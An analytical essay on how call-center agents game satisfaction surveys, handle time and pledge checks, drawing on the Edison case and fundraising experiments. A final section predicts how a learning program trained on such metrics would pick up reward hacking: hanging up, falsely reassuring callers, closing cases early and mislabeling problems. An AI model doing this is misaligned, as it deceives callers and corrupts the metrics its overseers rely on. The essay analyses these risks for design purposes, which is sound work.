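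The effect on Edison's scores depends on how many records planners altered. Edison sent Maritz 83,791 orders in 2002. If 70% of the customers would have given a favorable score, raising that to 75% would have required hiding about 5,600 orders, or 22% of those from dissatisfied customers. Edison had 202 planners that year, so each would have had to hide about 28 orders, or roughly one every two weeks. Edison's investigation identified at least 36 people who had engaged in misconduct. If only those 36 took part, each would have had to hide about three orders a week.

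The effect of these practices on the scores is unclear. Scores didn't fall appreciably after Edison stopped the practices in 2004, which suggests that the effect was small. But Edison had 296 planners by then, and better service may have made up for the end of the manipulation. The regulator gave more weight to the years 1998 to 2000, when scores exceeded their earlier level even though about half of the planners had retired in 1996. It concluded that the data were too unreliable to justify any reward. Edison had to refund $28 million in satisfaction rewards and forgo another $20 million. The total penalty, which also covered false injury records and other violations, was $146 million, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Penalizes Edison $146 Million for Falsifying Data* (2008).

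In WardsAuto's *Dealers Unhappy With Satisfaction Surveys*, a Nevada car dealer says staff at some dealerships use the same trick, entering a wrong address for an unhappy buyer, though he says his own staff don't. Neither case involves a phone agent hiding a caller from the survey. Phone agents usually have less opportunity to do this, because the phone system can record the caller's number without their help.

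### Reichheld's objection to bonuses

Many companies use the Net Promoter Score, which comes from asking customers how likely they are, from zero to ten, to recommend the company.

*Net Promoter Score = percentage answering 9 or 10 − percentage answering 0 to 6*

Fred Reichheld, who invented the Net Promoter Score, objects to tying frontline employees' bonuses to it. In *Net Promoter 3.0* (Harvard Business Review, 2021), he and two co-authors argue that this makes employees care more about their scores than about learning to serve customers better. They describe employees who plead with customers ("I'll lose my job if you don't rate me a 10") or bribe them with free oil changes, and a company that never surveys customers whose claims it denied.

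The subtraction makes this score even easier to inflate than a simple percentage. If the 70 satisfied callers in the earlier example all answer nine or ten and the other 30 answer six or less, the score is 40. If surveys from 20 of those 30 are missing, the score is 75, a gain of 35 points, compared with 17.5 for the simple percentage. Pleading also raises the score more with some callers than with others. Out of 100 replies, moving one caller from six to nine adds two points, from eight to nine adds one, and from nine to ten adds none.

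The article gives no figures on how often any of this happens, and Reichheld has an obvious interest in blaming the users of his score instead of the score. But his objection to linking pay to the score goes against his interest in one respect, since such links give companies another reason to adopt it. Rob Markey, who wrote a book with him, had been less strict. His *Before you link pay to customer feedback* allowed such links if a company first met five conditions and then watched for gaming.

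Reichheld and his co-authors propose adding a measure based on audited revenue, which an agent can't raise by pleading. Goodman, in *NPS and customer experience*, replies that this measure leaves some of the most serious practical problems unsolved. It wouldn't help a tax agency, whose callers can't switch to a competitor. Even in a company, it would be hard to work out which agent made a customer stay.

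### A 77% score without gaming

A satisfaction score can mislead even if no agent does anything wrong. The Canada Revenue Agency reported that on average 77% of callers were satisfied with their call experience. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that this figure came from surveys of less than 2% of answered calls and left out callers who never reached an agent. Complaints about service at the agency's contact centers rose 145% between 2021–22 and 2024–25.

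The survey can be accurate despite the small percentage, as long as the people who replied resemble those who didn't. Two percent of the 10.4 million calls answered in 2024–25 would be over 200,000 surveys, and even 10,000 replies from a random sample would have a margin of error below one percentage point.

Suppose only 60% of callers are satisfied, and 2.2% of the satisfied ones answer the survey while 1% of the others do. Out of 10,000 callers, 132 satisfied and 40 dissatisfied people reply.

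*reported satisfaction = 132 ÷ (132 + 40) ≈ 77%*

The error could also go the other way. If angry callers were 1.7 times as likely to reply as satisfied ones, true satisfaction would be about 85%. We can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth without knowing how the agency chose people to survey and how many refused.

The missing callers could matter more. In 2024–25, people abandoned 7.6 million calls before reaching an agent or the automated service. If we count each of these calls as a dissatisfied caller and apply the 77% to the answered calls, satisfaction drops to 44%. This is a rough illustration, because someone who gave up three times is counted three times, and some people hang up for reasons other than dissatisfaction.

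Even a perfect survey would show the agency only what callers thought of their calls, and some callers don't yet know that they got a wrong answer. *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (Syracuse University, 2026) examines whether surveys lead employees to favor visible friendliness over technical quality, which customers find harder to judge. *Relying on customer surveys alone may mask poor service* (Iowa State University) describes a study in which nine people wearing hidden cameras made 69 visits to banks to ask about a business loan. Overall satisfaction was similar among Black, Hispanic and white participants, but according to the study, such scores can hide poorer service. Training language models on user ratings has the same problem, because users may like an answer they can't check.

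### Taking the survey out of the agent's hands

The simplest remedy is to have the phone system automatically send the survey to the number it recorded. The agent then can't leave out callers she expects to be unhappy, but she can still encourage only the happy ones to reply, which raised her score to 82% in the earlier example. If the survey rates whoever spoke to the caller last, she can also transfer an angry caller so that a colleague gets the bad rating. Kellogg Insight describes a similar practice among freelancers, who cancel jobs that are going badly and give up their pay to avoid a low rating.

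Hiring an outside firm, another common suggestion, did not prevent the problem at Edison because its firm, Maritz, could only call the numbers it received. Ensing, who worked for Maritz, recommends using verifiable contact details and looking for dealerships with unusually many invalid ones. A call center could compare its agents in the same way.

Random sampling makes pleading less efficient. If the center surveys 2% of an agent's 1,200 calls a month, it gets at most 24 replies, and she doesn't know which callers will send them. A ten-second plea on every call would take her over three hours a month and add ten seconds to her average handle time.

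But 24 replies are too few to judge her by. If 70% of her callers are satisfied, chance alone can easily put her monthly score anywhere from about 52% to 88%. A manager who saw 87.5% couldn't tell whether she had kept unhappy callers out of the survey or had a lucky month. Each answer changes her score by about four points, so a single successful plea can make a visible difference. Combining several months of surveys would help with both problems, though a new agent would wait longer for useful feedback.

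A center can also forbid agents to mention scores. The car-rental company Enterprise bans any manipulation of its surveys and punishes violations severely. Markey and Ensing both say, without giving figures, that violations are rare there, even though promotions depend partly on the scores. Such a ban should be easier to enforce at a call center than at a car dealership, because the center can search its recordings for words like "survey" and "ten." But the search wouldn't catch an agent who described a routine rebate as a special favor.

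The ban would have to allow some useful conversations. In 2002 Edison's managers estimated that explaining the survey could add five percentage points to the planners' score, because some customers gave a four or less even though their comments expressed complete satisfaction. Explaining the scale to those customers would make the score more accurate, but the survey itself can do this for everyone without involving the person being rated. An agent should also be free to ask whether anything is still wrong, because if she fixes the problem, a higher score reflects better service. She is gaming the metric if she only asks the caller to leave the problem off the survey.

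None of these rules removes the reason to cheat, which depends on how the center turns scores into pay. If agents get a bonus only at 80%, an agent with 19 favorable answers out of 24 has 79% and misses it by one answer. Ensing recommends graduated rewards instead of all-or-nothing ones, so that one answer is worth less. If the bonus rose by $5 for each percentage point, one more favorable answer among the 24 would earn her about $20. She would still have a reason to ask for it, but probably not to beg.

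## Why some agents game the numbers and others do not

Agents in the same center usually have the same bonus, phones and reviewers, yet some cheat and others never do. Economists tend to start from the "rational cheater," a worker who cheats whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Sociologists who have worked in call centers give a messier account, in which agents are tired or angry, or don't want to let a colleague down.

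### When cheating pays

Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, put the rational cheater into a formula and then tested the idea at a telephone fundraising company. In simplified form, a worker makes one more false claim if:

*bonus × (1 − checking rate) > added risk of dismissal × value of the job + cost to her conscience*

The checking rate is the share of claims that the employer verifies. The agent loses the bonus on every false claim the employer catches. The value of the job is how much better off she is in it than in the next-best job she could get.

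Suppose an agent's bonus is $2 per claim and the job is worth $1,000 more to her than the alternative. Each false claim the employer catches raises her risk of dismissal by two percentage points. If she has no conscience, whether she makes false claims depends on the share of claims the employer checks.

| Checking rate | Expected gain from a false claim | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.80 | $2.00 |
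| 5% | $1.90 | $1.00 |
| 0% | $2.00 | $0 |

The agent stays honest at 10% and cheats at 5%. She holds back only because she might lose her job. Taking back the bonus would not stop her on its own, because she would be no worse off than if she had never made the false claim.

Nagin and colleagues compare this with two other accounts of why people cheat. In the first, which they associate with sociology, a person who thinks of herself as honest doesn't look for chances to cheat, so the checking rate hardly matters to her. Heavy checking might even make her less honest by signaling that her employer expects her to cheat. In the second, from psychology, some people can't resist a quick gain, and the threat of losing a job next month does little to stop them. Both accounts fit the formula, because a strong conscience makes the last term large and impulsiveness shrinks the value of the job toward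 zero.

If most workers are rational cheaters, they should cheat more when checks become rarer, and those who could easily find another job should increase their cheating the most.

### Sixteen sites and a hidden change in the checks

The company's employees worked at 16 sites, phoning people to ask for charitable donations. They received base pay plus a bonus for beating a target number of pledges. The company paid the bonus without waiting for the donations, which could take months to arrive, so an employee could report a pledge nobody had made.

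To catch this, headquarters called back a share of the supposed donors within hours. At the end of each week it told employees and their supervisors how many pledges were bad, and deducted them from the employees' bonuses. It rarely imposed a harsher penalty, because donors do change their minds, but an employee with an unusually high number of bad pledges could eventually lose their job. Employees knew about the callbacks but not how common they were.

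Each callback cost as much as the original call, so the chief executive wanted to know how few callbacks the company could manage with. Over the 60 weeks before June 1994, the company had lowered the checking rate from 25% to 10%. That month it cut the rate to 5% at 12 of the sites. At the other four it checked 25% of pledges but passed on only some of the results, so the rate looked to staff like 10%, 5%, 2% or zero. Eight weeks later it changed the apparent rate at three of the four. Neither the employees nor their immediate supervisors knew about any of this.

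Nagin and colleagues count a bad pledge as suspicious if the phone number was disconnected, or if the person who answered denied pledging or had only wanted information. They attribute it to bad luck if the donor had changed his mind.

With no apparent checks, there were about three more suspicious pledges for every 100 good ones than with a checking rate of 25%. This is a large increase, since the average was only about two per 100. The increase was 1.9 per 100 at an apparent rate of 5% but only 0.6 at 2%, although the model predicts more cheating at the lower rate. Only one site at a time had the 2% rate, so something particular to those sites may explain the smaller increase.

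The researchers also surveyed 156 employees at the four sites and followed their pledges. Getting away with suspicious pledges seems to have led employees to make more of them. For each one that an employee got away with one week, she had about 1.3 the next week. Suspicious pledges that the company reported back were not followed by more suspicious pledges, and neither were unreported pledges that had fallen through by bad luck. This suggests that the pattern was not just habitual cheats cheating every week.

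Over the whole 14 weeks the figure was lower, at about 0.5. Nagin and colleagues suggest that the most responsive employees worked out early that nobody was watching, and then learned little from another undetected pledge. They could have worked it out by talking to each other. The researchers roughly calculate that an employee who made four false claims a week would have a one-in-four chance of hearing about no suspicious pledges, even with 10% of them checked. The chance that three colleagues would all have such a week is under 2%, so a short conversation would be enough.

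The first two weeks are weaker evidence than they look. At the site with no apparent checks, suspicious pledges among the 39 surveyed employees rose from 81 in the first week to 124 in the second. But these employees already had about two each in the first week, before they could have learned of the change, while employees at the other sites had fewer than one each. At the site where the apparent rate stayed at 10%, the number rose from 17 to 28, a larger percentage increase. The later weeks are more convincing because the company had changed the rates around by then, and the effect persisted when the researchers compared the same people across weeks.

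### Who cheated more

At the site with no apparent checks, 23 of the 39 employees had no more suspicious pledges in the second week than in the first. Over the whole experiment, the median employee had almost no suspicious pledges in a typical week, while an employee at the 95th percentile had about three to ten.

The honest employees were probably giving up money. An employee with one suspicious pledge in the week of the survey earned about $41 a month more (roughly 5% of average pay) than an otherwise similar employee with none.

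Employees' feelings about the company best distinguished the two groups. The survey asked whether it cared about them, whether it took advantage of them and whether it was a good place to work. Among employees with a better opinion of it than the median, each suspicious pledge they got away with was followed by 0.89 suspicious pledges the next week, compared with 1.60 among those with a worse opinion. The employees answered before they could have noticed the change in checks, so they were not excusing what they did afterward, but they could have been excusing earlier cheating, since false pledges were possible all along.

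The formula allows two explanations. Employees who like the company may value the job more and so be more afraid of losing it, or they may feel worse about cheating an employer that treats them well. Employees who expected to have trouble finding another job responded with 1.31 suspicious pledges the next week for each one they got away with, compared with 0.73 for those who thought an equally good job would be easy to find. This is evidence against the first explanation, because fear of losing the job should have made the employees with worse prospects careful too.

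This counts against the simple model of rational cheating, in which employees cheat least when they have the most to lose. Nagin and colleagues lean toward conscience as the explanation for the difference in attitudes. They can only speculate about the odd result on other jobs. Some employees may have expected trouble finding work because they knew they had poor impulse control, which would also make them more likely to cheat. The company also paid close to what many of its staff could earn elsewhere, so employees may not have been very afraid of losing their jobs.

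### Paying callers to beat each other

Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016), in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, varied the pay instead of the checks. They hired 81 people in Chicago to phone for a charity for one evening each. Every call list had two strangers for each past donor. Callers reported pledges from 7.1% of calls to past donors and 0.6% of calls to strangers. But the charity also wanted new donors, so callers were told to phone everyone in order and check a box for each outcome.

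A caller who wanted more pledges could skip the strangers and check boxes as if she had phoned them. If she checked "wrong number" or "no pledge," the charity lost a possible donor. She believed that a stranger marked "no answer" would go onto the list of a caller in the next shift, who would waste time on the call. Flory and colleagues call this sabotage. The callers had no reason to suspect that anyone would compare the boxes with the phone's record of dialed numbers.

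Some callers earned a flat $12 an hour. Others competed with a caller in the next shift, and whoever raised more in pledges got an extra $8 an hour. A third group had the same contest but learned on arrival that their base pay would be twice as high. The table shows the share of callers who did each thing at least once.

| Pay per hour | Callers | Skipped a stranger and lied about it | Left the stranger for the next caller | Took the stranger off the list |
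|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 16 | 50% | 31% | 31% |
| $8, or $16 for winning | 16 | 94% | 63% | 69% |
| $16, or $24 for winning | 32 | 69% | 47% | 50% |

The contest raised the number of cheats from eight to 15 out of 16, as one would expect of rational cheaters. The cheating in the first row is harder to explain, because callers on a flat wage gained nothing by skipping anyone. They may have found calling strangers unpleasant, and some may have checked the wrong box.

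The third row doesn't fit well either. Winning was worth the same $20 in both contests, but fewer callers cheated when everyone had received a raise. Flory and colleagues think the callers were repaying generosity and were generous to their rivals too. Among callers in the contest with the raise, 87.5% wrote comments on the list that might help a later caller, compared with 62.5% in the contest without it. I would not rely too heavily on this comparison.

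The drop from 94% to 69% is borderline statistically significant in groups this small. Callers who got the raise also had more pay to lose if they were caught.

Even in the contests, the callers passed up some effective ways to cheat. A caller who cared only about winning would have crossed off the past donors she hadn't dialed, so that her rival couldn't call them, but callers did this with only 0.6% of those donors. The contest didn't noticeably lead them to invent pledges either. About 69% of callers on flat pay reported at least one pledge that never turned into a donation, compared with 63% in the first contest. At the company that Nagin and colleagues studied, false pledges were the main way to cheat. The Chicago callers may have been unwilling to tell a lie that would send a pledge card to someone who hadn't agreed to give.

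The contest changed both the money and the sense of rivalry, so we can't tell which made people cheat. A fourth group of 17 callers could choose between the flat wage and the contest, and 16 chose the flat wage. Almost none of them could gain by beating a colleague, yet Flory and colleagues estimate that they were about 20 percentage points more likely to cheat than callers who were given the flat wage without a choice. Perhaps hearing about a contest made them competitive, though a difference of this size could also be chance.

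### From fundraising to support lines

Both experiments were on outbound fundraising, in which agents phone strangers and ask for money. A support agent takes incoming calls, so she can't invent a caller or pick the easy ones from a list. Anyone she cheats also called for a reason, and may well call again if she doesn't help.

So the repeat call serves as a free check on her work. The fundraising company had to pay for every callback, whereas a support center only has to look at who phoned again. But callers who don't realize they got a wrong answer won't phone again. A center depends on reviewers to check those calls, and if they listen to five of an agent's 1,200 calls a month, the checking rate is 0.4%. That is much closer to zero, the rate at which the fundraisers cheated most, than to 10%.

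For a support agent, marking an unsolved case as resolved is much like reporting a pledge that nobody made. A center could check for it in the same way, by phoning a random sample of customers whose cases she had closed. Support agents would probably also respond to how often they were checked, and those who felt badly treated would probably respond more. The Houston operator's short calls fit this, since they jumped after supervisors stopped watching her closely.

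The percentages don't carry over to support centers. The Chicago callers worked for one evening and had no future at the charity to protect. Nagin and colleagues point out that conscience is less likely to restrain people when turnover is high and conversations are brief and happen only once. Many support centers have both conditions, but agents may find it harder to cheat a caller who has described a problem to them than a stranger who has just declined to donate.

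### Getting out of calls

Some agents dodge calls whether or not it improves a score. Managers refer to this as call avoidance, and Maximus' *IN R/CCC EO Call Avoidance Policy* (2022) lists the practices that this large contractor forbids. The effects in the table follow from the metrics' formulas, not from the policy.

| Forbidden practice | Likely effect on the agent's scores |
|---|---|
| Disconnecting a call on purpose | Lowers handle time |
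| Muting a caller who has just come through | Lowers handle time if the caller soon gives up |
| Sending the call back to the queue or to another one | Lowers handle time but raises the transfer rate |
| Refusing to use the translation service | Lowers handle time if the call ends sooner, but may lead to a repeat call |
| Tampering with the phone so that it can't receive calls | Leaves averages per call unchanged |
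| Walking away while "available" | Leaves averages per call unchanged but adds unanswered calls |

The last two give the agent a rest without making her look faster. Logging a break at an unscheduled time would lower her schedule adherence, but these two may protect it because the system still records her as available while she is away.

An agent can also avoid calls by choosing a false status code. Maximus has "Not Ready" codes for breaks, lunch, training, meetings and so on, and an agent could choose "meeting" when there isn't one. Two codes, "non task work" and "Available, no ACD" (automatic call distribution), require a manager's approval. Judging by its name, the second shows the agent as available while the system sends her no calls, which would make it the best code for avoiding them.

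Suppose an agent wants an extra 50 minutes of rest in an eight-hour day of 480-second calls. If she pretends to be writing notes, the 50 minutes count as after-call work and add about 56 seconds to her average handle time over the 54 or so calls she still has time for. If she selects the "meeting" code instead when she is scheduled to take calls, her adherence drops to about 90%. Her scores get worse either way, so she isn't doing it to improve them. She will presumably pick whichever code her manager is least likely to question.

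The policy shows which practices managers worry about, but not how common they are. Four of its six items include the word "intentionally," so a manager enforcing them has to show that the agent acted on purpose, which auditors of the US tax phone lines could seldom do.

### What agents do for a rest

The best descriptions of why agents avoid calls come from researchers who took the job themselves. In *Slammin’, Scammin’, Smokin’, and Leavin’*, Woodcock (2019) describes working undercover at a call center that sold insurance. Each computer timed the agents' 15-minute breaks, but supervisors had to walk along the rows to read the timers. An agent coming back from a cigarette could log in and out to reset the timer, then spend more time in the break room.

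Sometimes the system ran out of numbers to dial, and only a supervisor could load more. The agents would exchange glances and say nothing for as long as they could. They disapproved of anyone who reported the problem immediately, since that ended everyone's rest. They also prolonged the motivational sessions before each shift by asking questions and pretending to be interested, which delayed the first call by up to 45 minutes.

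None of this raised anyone's sales. The reason for it was the strain of the work, and the classic account of that strain is Taylor and Bain's *'An assembly line in the head'* (1999). Woodcock quotes their view that call-center work is "intrinsically demanding, repetitive and, frequently, stressful." In *'What Happens when the Phone goes Wild?'*, Knights and McCabe (1998) studied telephone-banking staff after a reorganization that was supposed to give them more varied work. Some may have welcomed the variety, but for those who kept their jobs the work could also become more stressful and intense.

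Support agents also look for rest. The sociologist Lloyd spent six months undercover at a center in northeast England that handled calls for a broadband company. In his first week on the phones, an experienced agent taught the newcomers to log in a few minutes early and keep their first two breaks short so they could stretch the last one by a minute or two. She told them, "don't give them any more of your time than you have to."

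Lloyd calls this disobedience and keeps the word resistance for attempts to change working conditions, which often involve some personal sacrifice. The distinction is useful because it is easy to mistake a long cigarette break for resistance. Bain and Taylor (2000) had good reason to emphasize resistance in *Entrapped by the ‘electronic panopticon’?*, since they were answering a claim that surveillance in call centers was close to perfect. But an agent who gets around the surveillance may only want a five-minute rest.

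### Grievances, fear and colleagues

Resentment gives agents both a reason to cheat and a justification for it. *Workplace resistance in an Irish call centre* (Mulholland, 2004) describes a center where agents faked sales. When they reached only answering machines, they carried on as if they were talking to a customer and then recorded a sale (Karlsson, 2012, *Call Centre Vocabulary*). One agent said the company had promised £5 an hour, rising to £6, plus bonuses, "but we never got more than £4.50." This agent thought it was all right if others were faking sales. Mulholland traces the conflict to pay, productivity demands and the intensity of the work.

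This agrees with the survey at the fundraising company, where employees who thought less of their employer cheated more. The agents may also have been excusing themselves, since they had a bonus to gain. Lloyd and his colleagues had grievances too. Managers changed their shifts at short notice, and he lost three days of paid holiday because the company had rejected every date he asked for. He compares this with the minutes that agents took back, which seem trivial beside it.

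Opportunity also matters. Woodcock is sure that agents at his center would have faked sales if they had found a reliable way. They couldn't, because the center recorded every sale and a quality team checked it. The two centers differed in many other ways, but the comparison fits the rational cheater model rather well.

Fear can push agents toward gaming or away from it. One of the clearer examples of gaming on a support line comes from the broadband center, where agents earned the minimum wage. Managers wrote each agent's handle time on a whiteboard, in red if it was above the average. Lloyd reports in *Efficiency, productivity and targets* that this caused anxiety and embarrassment, and that agents cut corners by leaving a single line of notes on a customer's account. This shortens after-call work but leaves less information for whoever takes the customer's next call.

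At Woodcock's center, by contrast, fear discouraged some gaming. One agent hung up whenever a customer answered, and the supervisors noticed because his records showed almost no time on calls. They fired him mid-shift, then held a meeting of at least half an hour to tell everyone else what would happen to anyone who copied him. The agents kept stretching their breaks, which was much harder to prove.

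Colleagues pass on the tricks and put pressure on anyone who might spoil them, so an agent who would never have thought of resetting a timer may do it because everyone else does. These studies each cover one or two workplaces, and the researchers were looking for misbehavior, so the studies are better evidence of what agents do and why than of how many do it.

### The motives

Money aside, the experiments, cases and workplace studies point to seven motives. Conscience is the only one that mainly holds agents back.

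| Motive | What it does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | Leads agents to stretch breaks, idle, misuse status codes or hang up | Good, from the Israeli bank and the undercover studies |
| Escape from abuse | Could lead an agent to mute or cut off an angry caller | Thin. Lloyd reports that customers shouted at agents, which doesn't show that agents hung up on them |
| Fear of dismissal | Makes agents protect a visible score, but deters cheating that is easy to catch | Mixed. At the fundraising company, those who expected trouble finding another job did not cheat significantly more or less overall, but they responded more strongly to getting away with a suspicious pledge |
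| Resentment | Makes cheating feel fair | Fairly good, from the fundraising survey and the Irish center |
| Rivalry | Leads agents to make a colleague's work harder | Moderate, since the Chicago contest changed the pay as well |
| Loyalty to colleagues | Spreads tricks and discourages agents from reporting them | Good for Woodcock's center, but little is known about others |
| Conscience | Stops some agents from cheating even when nobody seems to check | Indirect. Many fundraisers passed up easy gains, but nobody measured conscience itself |

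## What the metrics alone would teach a learning program

A learning program starts training with none of these motives, but it could still arrive at many of the same practices, because most of them raise a score whatever the motive.

### When a learner finds a practice

A learner will tend to pick up a practice if four things are true:

- It can take the action.
- The action raises its reward, even after any penalties.
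- It tries the action during training, or already does it sometimes because of earlier training.
- The gain arrives soon enough for the training method to credit it to the action.

The center decides what the program can do. Without a disconnect command, the program can't hang up, though it might get callers to leave by staying silent. It also can't take anyone off the survey list if it has no access to that list.

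Whether the learning program tries a particular practice is partly luck. If it falsely reassures one caller in 1,000 at random, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 training calls, and a 99% chance in 5,000. A scheme that needs three unusual steps, each with a one-in-100 chance, comes up about once in a million calls. In the games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models often took several rounds to discover an exploit, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again.

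Predicting when a practice will take over is harder. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) records 325 training runs in which language models could cheat on programming tasks. Models that cheated more at the start did not always reach a 50% cheating rate sooner. The order of the tasks and the number of attempts at each one also affected the timing, which varied even between runs with identical settings. So a center can tell from the conditions which practices its reward favors, but not in which week they will appear.

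Training also has to connect a result to the action that caused it, a problem researchers call credit assignment. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes it as the core bottleneck in training language models by reward, and one that gets worse as the chain of actions grows more complex. According to *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), the difficulty is greatest for decisions far from the final result. Hanging up saves time within seconds, so it is easy to credit, but a wrong answer that costs the caller money two years later is much harder to trace back to the call.

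*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "present" if a behavior would improve performance, "revealed" if the training method would teach that behavior given enough capacity and experience, and "pursued" if the learner ends up doing it. A scorecard can therefore contain an incentive to cheat that a particular learner never acts on.

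### Three ways to handle a call

Suppose a learner answers calls about late tax refunds. It loses one point per minute and earns *R* points for every caller who doesn't phone again within seven days. *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (2018) describes a program with a similar reward, which earned a reward for completing the user's task and received a small penalty for each turn of the conversation.

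The learner can solve the problem, falsely reassure the caller that the refund is on its way, or hang up. The figures are hypothetical.

| Action | Minutes | Chance of no repeat call | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 10.2 | 90% | 0.9*R* − 10.2 |
| Falsely reassure the caller | 3 | 55% | 0.55*R* − 3 |
| Hang up | 0.2 | 10% | 0.1*R* − 0.2 |

Hanging up and reassurance earn the same when:

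*0.1R − 0.2 = 0.55R − 3, so R = 2.8 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 6.2*

Reassurance and solving earn the same when:

*0.55R − 3 = 0.9R − 10.2, so R = 7.2 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 20.6*

Hanging up is therefore best when *R* is below about 6.2, reassurance is best from there up to about 20.6, and solving is best above that. Solving takes 7.2 minutes longer than reassurance but prevents a repeat only 35 percentage points more often, so to get honest work, the center has to value a call without a repeat at more than 20 minutes of the learner's time, twice as long as solving the problem takes.

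If the learner could only solve or hang up, solving would earn more points than hanging up once *R* passed 12.5. A manager who had considered only hang-ups might therefore set *R* at 15. False reassurance would then earn 5.25 points, compared with 3.3 for solving and 1.3 for hanging up.

These limits apply when the number of calls is fixed. If the learner works a fixed shift and another caller is always waiting, its score depends on points per minute, as in the online game about transfers. It loses one point every minute whatever it does, so only the earnings differ. Hanging up earns 0.5*R* per minute, reassurance 0.18*R* and solving 0.09*R*, so hanging up is best at any *R* and raising *R* doesn't help. In eight hours the learner could hang up on 2,400 people, of whom 240 would not call back, or help 47, of whom 42 would not.

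The center can fix this by subtracting points for each repeat call as well as giving points when a caller doesn't call back. In this example, solving the problem earns the most points per minute once the penalty for a repeat call exceeds about 68% of *R*.

### What a longer window changes

If the number of calls is again fixed, a longer repeat-call window would catch more of the callers who waited for the refund before phoning again, so reassurance would look less successful. We assume that the other two percentages stay the same, because callers whose problem was solved still have no reason to phone, and most people whom the learner hung up on had already called back within the old window.

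| Reassured callers who don't phone again within the window | Hanging up is best | Reassurance is best | Solving is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | *R* below 6.2 | 6.2 to 20.6 | above 20.6 |
| 40% | *R* below 9.3 | 9.3 to 14.4 | above 14.4 |
| 30% | *R* below 12.5 | never | above 12.5 |

With a longer window, the center gives up less for honesty, but hanging up is also the best choice over a wider range. When *R* is 8, a change from 55% to 40% makes the learner switch from reassuring callers to hanging up on them. So a center should check that *R* is high enough before lengthening the window.

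Unrelated calls raise the limits again. If one caller in ten calls about something else during the longer window, each chance of no repeat falls by a tenth, and the 14.4 in the middle row rises to 16.

The longer wait for the result can also be a problem, because many training methods give later rewards less weight. If a method discounts rewards by 2% a day, points count for 87% of their value after seven days and 55% after 30 days. With a seven-day window, *R* then has to exceed 23.7 before solving is best. If the 40% in the table came from a 30-day window, *R* would have to exceed 26.4, so the delay would more than cancel the benefit. Developers can avoid this by waiting until each call's window has closed, then training on the call and its result together. The learner improves more slowly but doesn't undervalue the result.

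### Adding penalties

With *R* at 15 and the original window, false reassurance earns 1.95 points more than solving. Reviewers could remove that advantage with an expected fine of just over 1.95 points per false reassurance. If they check 10% of calls, the fine for each one caught has to be about 20 points. If they check 0.4%, the rate in the earlier support-center example, it has to be about 490 points.

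Frequent mild fines and rare severe ones may affect training differently even when the expected fine is the same, because a learner has to experience fines to learn from them. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, compared audits of small language models at the same expected fine and found that frequent mild ones improved the answers more than rare severe ones. They think this is partly because a rare, huge fine lets a few examples dominate the training.

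A center can have software review every call, but the learner can then exploit whatever the software misses. The two scoring programs in that experiment couldn't check facts, and models learned to give whatever answers their scorer happened to rate higher. Models trained on one scorer learned to invent details, while those trained on the other mostly explained how to look things up instead of answering factual questions.

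Like a human agent, a learner could also stay on the line just long enough to pass a short-call limit. It loses only 0.15 points by hanging up after 21 seconds instead of 12, so it would learn to wait if calls under 20 seconds carried any larger penalty. The same experiment showed an early sign of this behavior, with models that seemed to cluster just below the level that triggered an audit. The effect was small, and the difference from models that faced random audits could be due to chance.

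### Schemes that take two steps

False reassurance works in one step, but some practices need an earlier action that is not rewarded on its own. For example, suppose the learner records what the caller wants, and a reviewer later judges whether it solved the recorded problem. When a caller wants missing money, the learner could record "asked about refund status", read out the status and pass the review.

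Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. They found it in a similar setting, where a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Their alternative rewards each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later. A learner trained this way would not be rewarded for making its later work easier with an easy description, unless the overseer mistakenly approved of it. This training does not prevent one-step practices such as false reassurance.

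A learner that answers calls needs the overseer's judgment. If it were trained only on the immediate penalty for each minute, it would end every call right away, because the points for preventing a repeat call arrive days later.

Programs trained to pursue only immediate reward can also start acting for later gains. Krueger and colleagues tested simple learners that ignored later gains, as intended. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the bottom fifth with copies of the top fifth. Some of the learners then acted for later gains, although the reward had not changed. A call center that ran ten learners and copied the best two every month would likewise favor any whose habits paid off within the month, including telling callers to wait.

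### Predictions for each practice

The table applies the four conditions to a learner that talks to callers and trains on the metric each practice affects.

| Practice | Prediction | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging up | Likely if handle time dominates the reward, since the gain is immediate | Charging the learner for the callback, or removing its disconnect command |
| Transfer | Likely for long calls if the learner pays only for its own minutes | Counting everyone's time on the problem |
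| Quickest answer | Very likely, since it takes only a slight change in wording and few callers notice | Frequent accuracy checks that carry enough weight |
| Early closure | Almost certain if the learner enters the closing code and nobody checks | Letting the caller or a reviewer close the case |
| Delaying repeat calls | Likely if the learner varies the waits it quotes and training uses the later result | Varying the window, or comparing quoted waits with real ones |
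| Asking for scores | Likely to appear, but to last only if it works | Evidence that callers respond, or a penalty for mentioning the survey |
| Survey selection | Very likely if the learner can decide who gets the survey, otherwise impossible | Having the phone system send it automatically |
| Idling | Unlikely while calls earn points on average | Free idle time combined with calls that lose points |
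| Sabotage | Unlikely under an individual reward | A reward for rank, with colleagues within reach |

The prediction about delaying repeat calls goes beyond what anyone has caught human agents doing. An agent would have to think of the trick, know the length of the window and be willing to mislead people. A learning program needs only some variation in what it tells callers, because the calls in which it quotes a longer wait score higher even if it has no information about the window. In the earlier example, telling callers to wait ten days raised measured resolution by 18 points. With 200 calls of each kind, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

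Human agents ask customers for survey scores, but the experiments found little or no benefit. A learner that started from a language model would probably do the same now and then, because it was trained on text by people who make such requests. If the requests don't work, training wouldn't make them more frequent, and would slowly discourage them because they take a few seconds. Human agents may keep asking because they rarely get enough survey replies to find out that it doesn't help.

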